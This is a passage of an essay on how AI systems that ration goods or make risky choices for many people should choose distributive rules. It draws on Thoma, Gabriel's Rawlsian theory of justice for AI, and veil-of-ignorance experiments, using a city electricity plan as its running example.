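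It also matters whether the failures happen independently. If one flaw affects everyone, the same 99.9 percent could mean the machine usually protects the entire population and occasionally protects nobody. The expected number of people harmed is the same, but a government could support a thousand people every year much more easily than a million once in a thousand years.

In *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), an article for LSE, the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that designers can reach different answers depending on whether they consider one person's decision or all the machine's decisions together. Given a choice between a certain 4 units and an even chance of 12 or nothing, a cautious person could reasonably take the 4. Across a million independent choices, the gamble is almost certain to average very close to 6 units, so someone responsible for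 the total would want the machine to gamble every time. But if each of those choices were for a different person, about half a million people would get nothing.

Copying people's attitudes to risk wouldn't settle the question. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* points out that people tend to treat small and large gambles in ways that are inconsistent under expected utility theory, and that the theory doesn't identify which attitude to correct. In experiments on inequality and risk, the students in Xiamen, who chose among small payments, were much less averse to risk than the Swedes who chose among whole incomes. A machine that copied the students would therefore accept gambles that one copying the Swedes would refuse.

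Han and colleagues raise another problem with scale. Goods that can't be divided often have no perfectly fair allocation, so people have to accept an approximation. If many AI systems apply the same strict standard, they may all reject agreements that the people they represent would have accepted. Copies of the same model lack the variety found among human negotiators, some of whom may be flexible when others are too demanding.

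### A procedure or a majority

The strongest argument for using the veil to govern AI concerns how people choose a rule, not which rule students preferred in experiments. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, starts from Rawls's claim that principles of justice apply to the basic structure of society. AI systems already influence who gets parole, welfare, credit and housing. Gabriel argues that such systems are part of the basic structure because they deeply affect people's prospects and help determine whether many separate decisions gradually produce inequalities that undermine people's equal standing.

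If so, a company can't justify these systems only by its own aims or its engineers' values. Citizens must be able to know the principles behind the systems and accept them despite their different moral beliefs. Choosing behind a veil is one way to look for such principles, since nobody can design a rule to favour herself. Weidinger and colleagues propose the veil for selecting AI principles for much the same reason.

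Gabriel goes further and applies Rawls's own principles. An AI system in the basic structure must respect basic liberties and support fair equality of opportunity. Under the difference principle, it must also do as much for the worst-off as any alternative design could, rather than just leave them better off than before. If hours of electricity were the only thing at stake, the difference principle would require plan 4.

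One could object that the difference principle applies to institutions as a whole, so a single machine needn't satisfy it alone. The city might adopt plan 1 and use some of the extra economic output to compensate district D. Gabriel replies that later transfers can miss opportunities to prevent inequality, and that money may not repair damage to people's self-respect. This reply is persuasive when the loss is hard to compensate, as it is for someone who can't refrigerate medicine, but weaker when a payment would replace what residents lost and the city can be relied on to make it.

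The human experiments also create some tension within Gabriel's view. Most groups behind a laboratory veil rejected the difference principle as a rule for incomes. Gabriel can reply that those groups weren't in Rawls's original position, but a government that wants citizens to accept its AI systems would still have to explain why it chose a stricter standard than most citizens prefer.

None of this means engineers should simply encode the most popular answer. Neuman points out that a population could strongly support a discriminatory policy without making it just. A majority may also agree on a type of rule but not on a particular outcome. Suppose 78 percent of the city's residents want a floor, with 40 percent of all residents preferring plan 2 and 38 percent preferring plan 3. A large majority supports the floor, but whichever of the two plans the machine adopts, most residents would have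 preferred another.

Training a model on people's answers can hide this disagreement. When Han and colleagues trained Phi-4 on the human judgments about treasure, it improved on some questions mainly by learning to give the most common answer. A second model became much less accurate on the questions about swapping. The researchers attribute these results to the small amount of human data available, so better data might improve them. But even a system that has accurately learned what people think can't act on everyone's view at once if it must give one answer to each case.

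Developers don't have to give a general-purpose model a single distributive rule. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to treat ethics as an open question instead of adopting a fixed framework, and to think of its responses as policies by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message. This lets Claude divide medicine, for example, differently from bonuses. But people can't check in advance which division the model will choose, whereas they could with a published floor. For a system that rations electricity or decides who receives welfare, Gabriel's demand for public justification is a reason to prefer a written rule.

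To write a rule using the veil, the city could show residents the four plans, explain what 2, 6, 8 or 9 hours would mean for a household, and have them choose without knowing which district would be theirs. Residents already know where they live, so officials could ask them to imagine that they don't, or put the same choice to people in another city before anyone knows which of its districts will be hardest to supply. Either way, the people in district D would need a chance to challenge the result, because they are the most likely to know what the table has left out.
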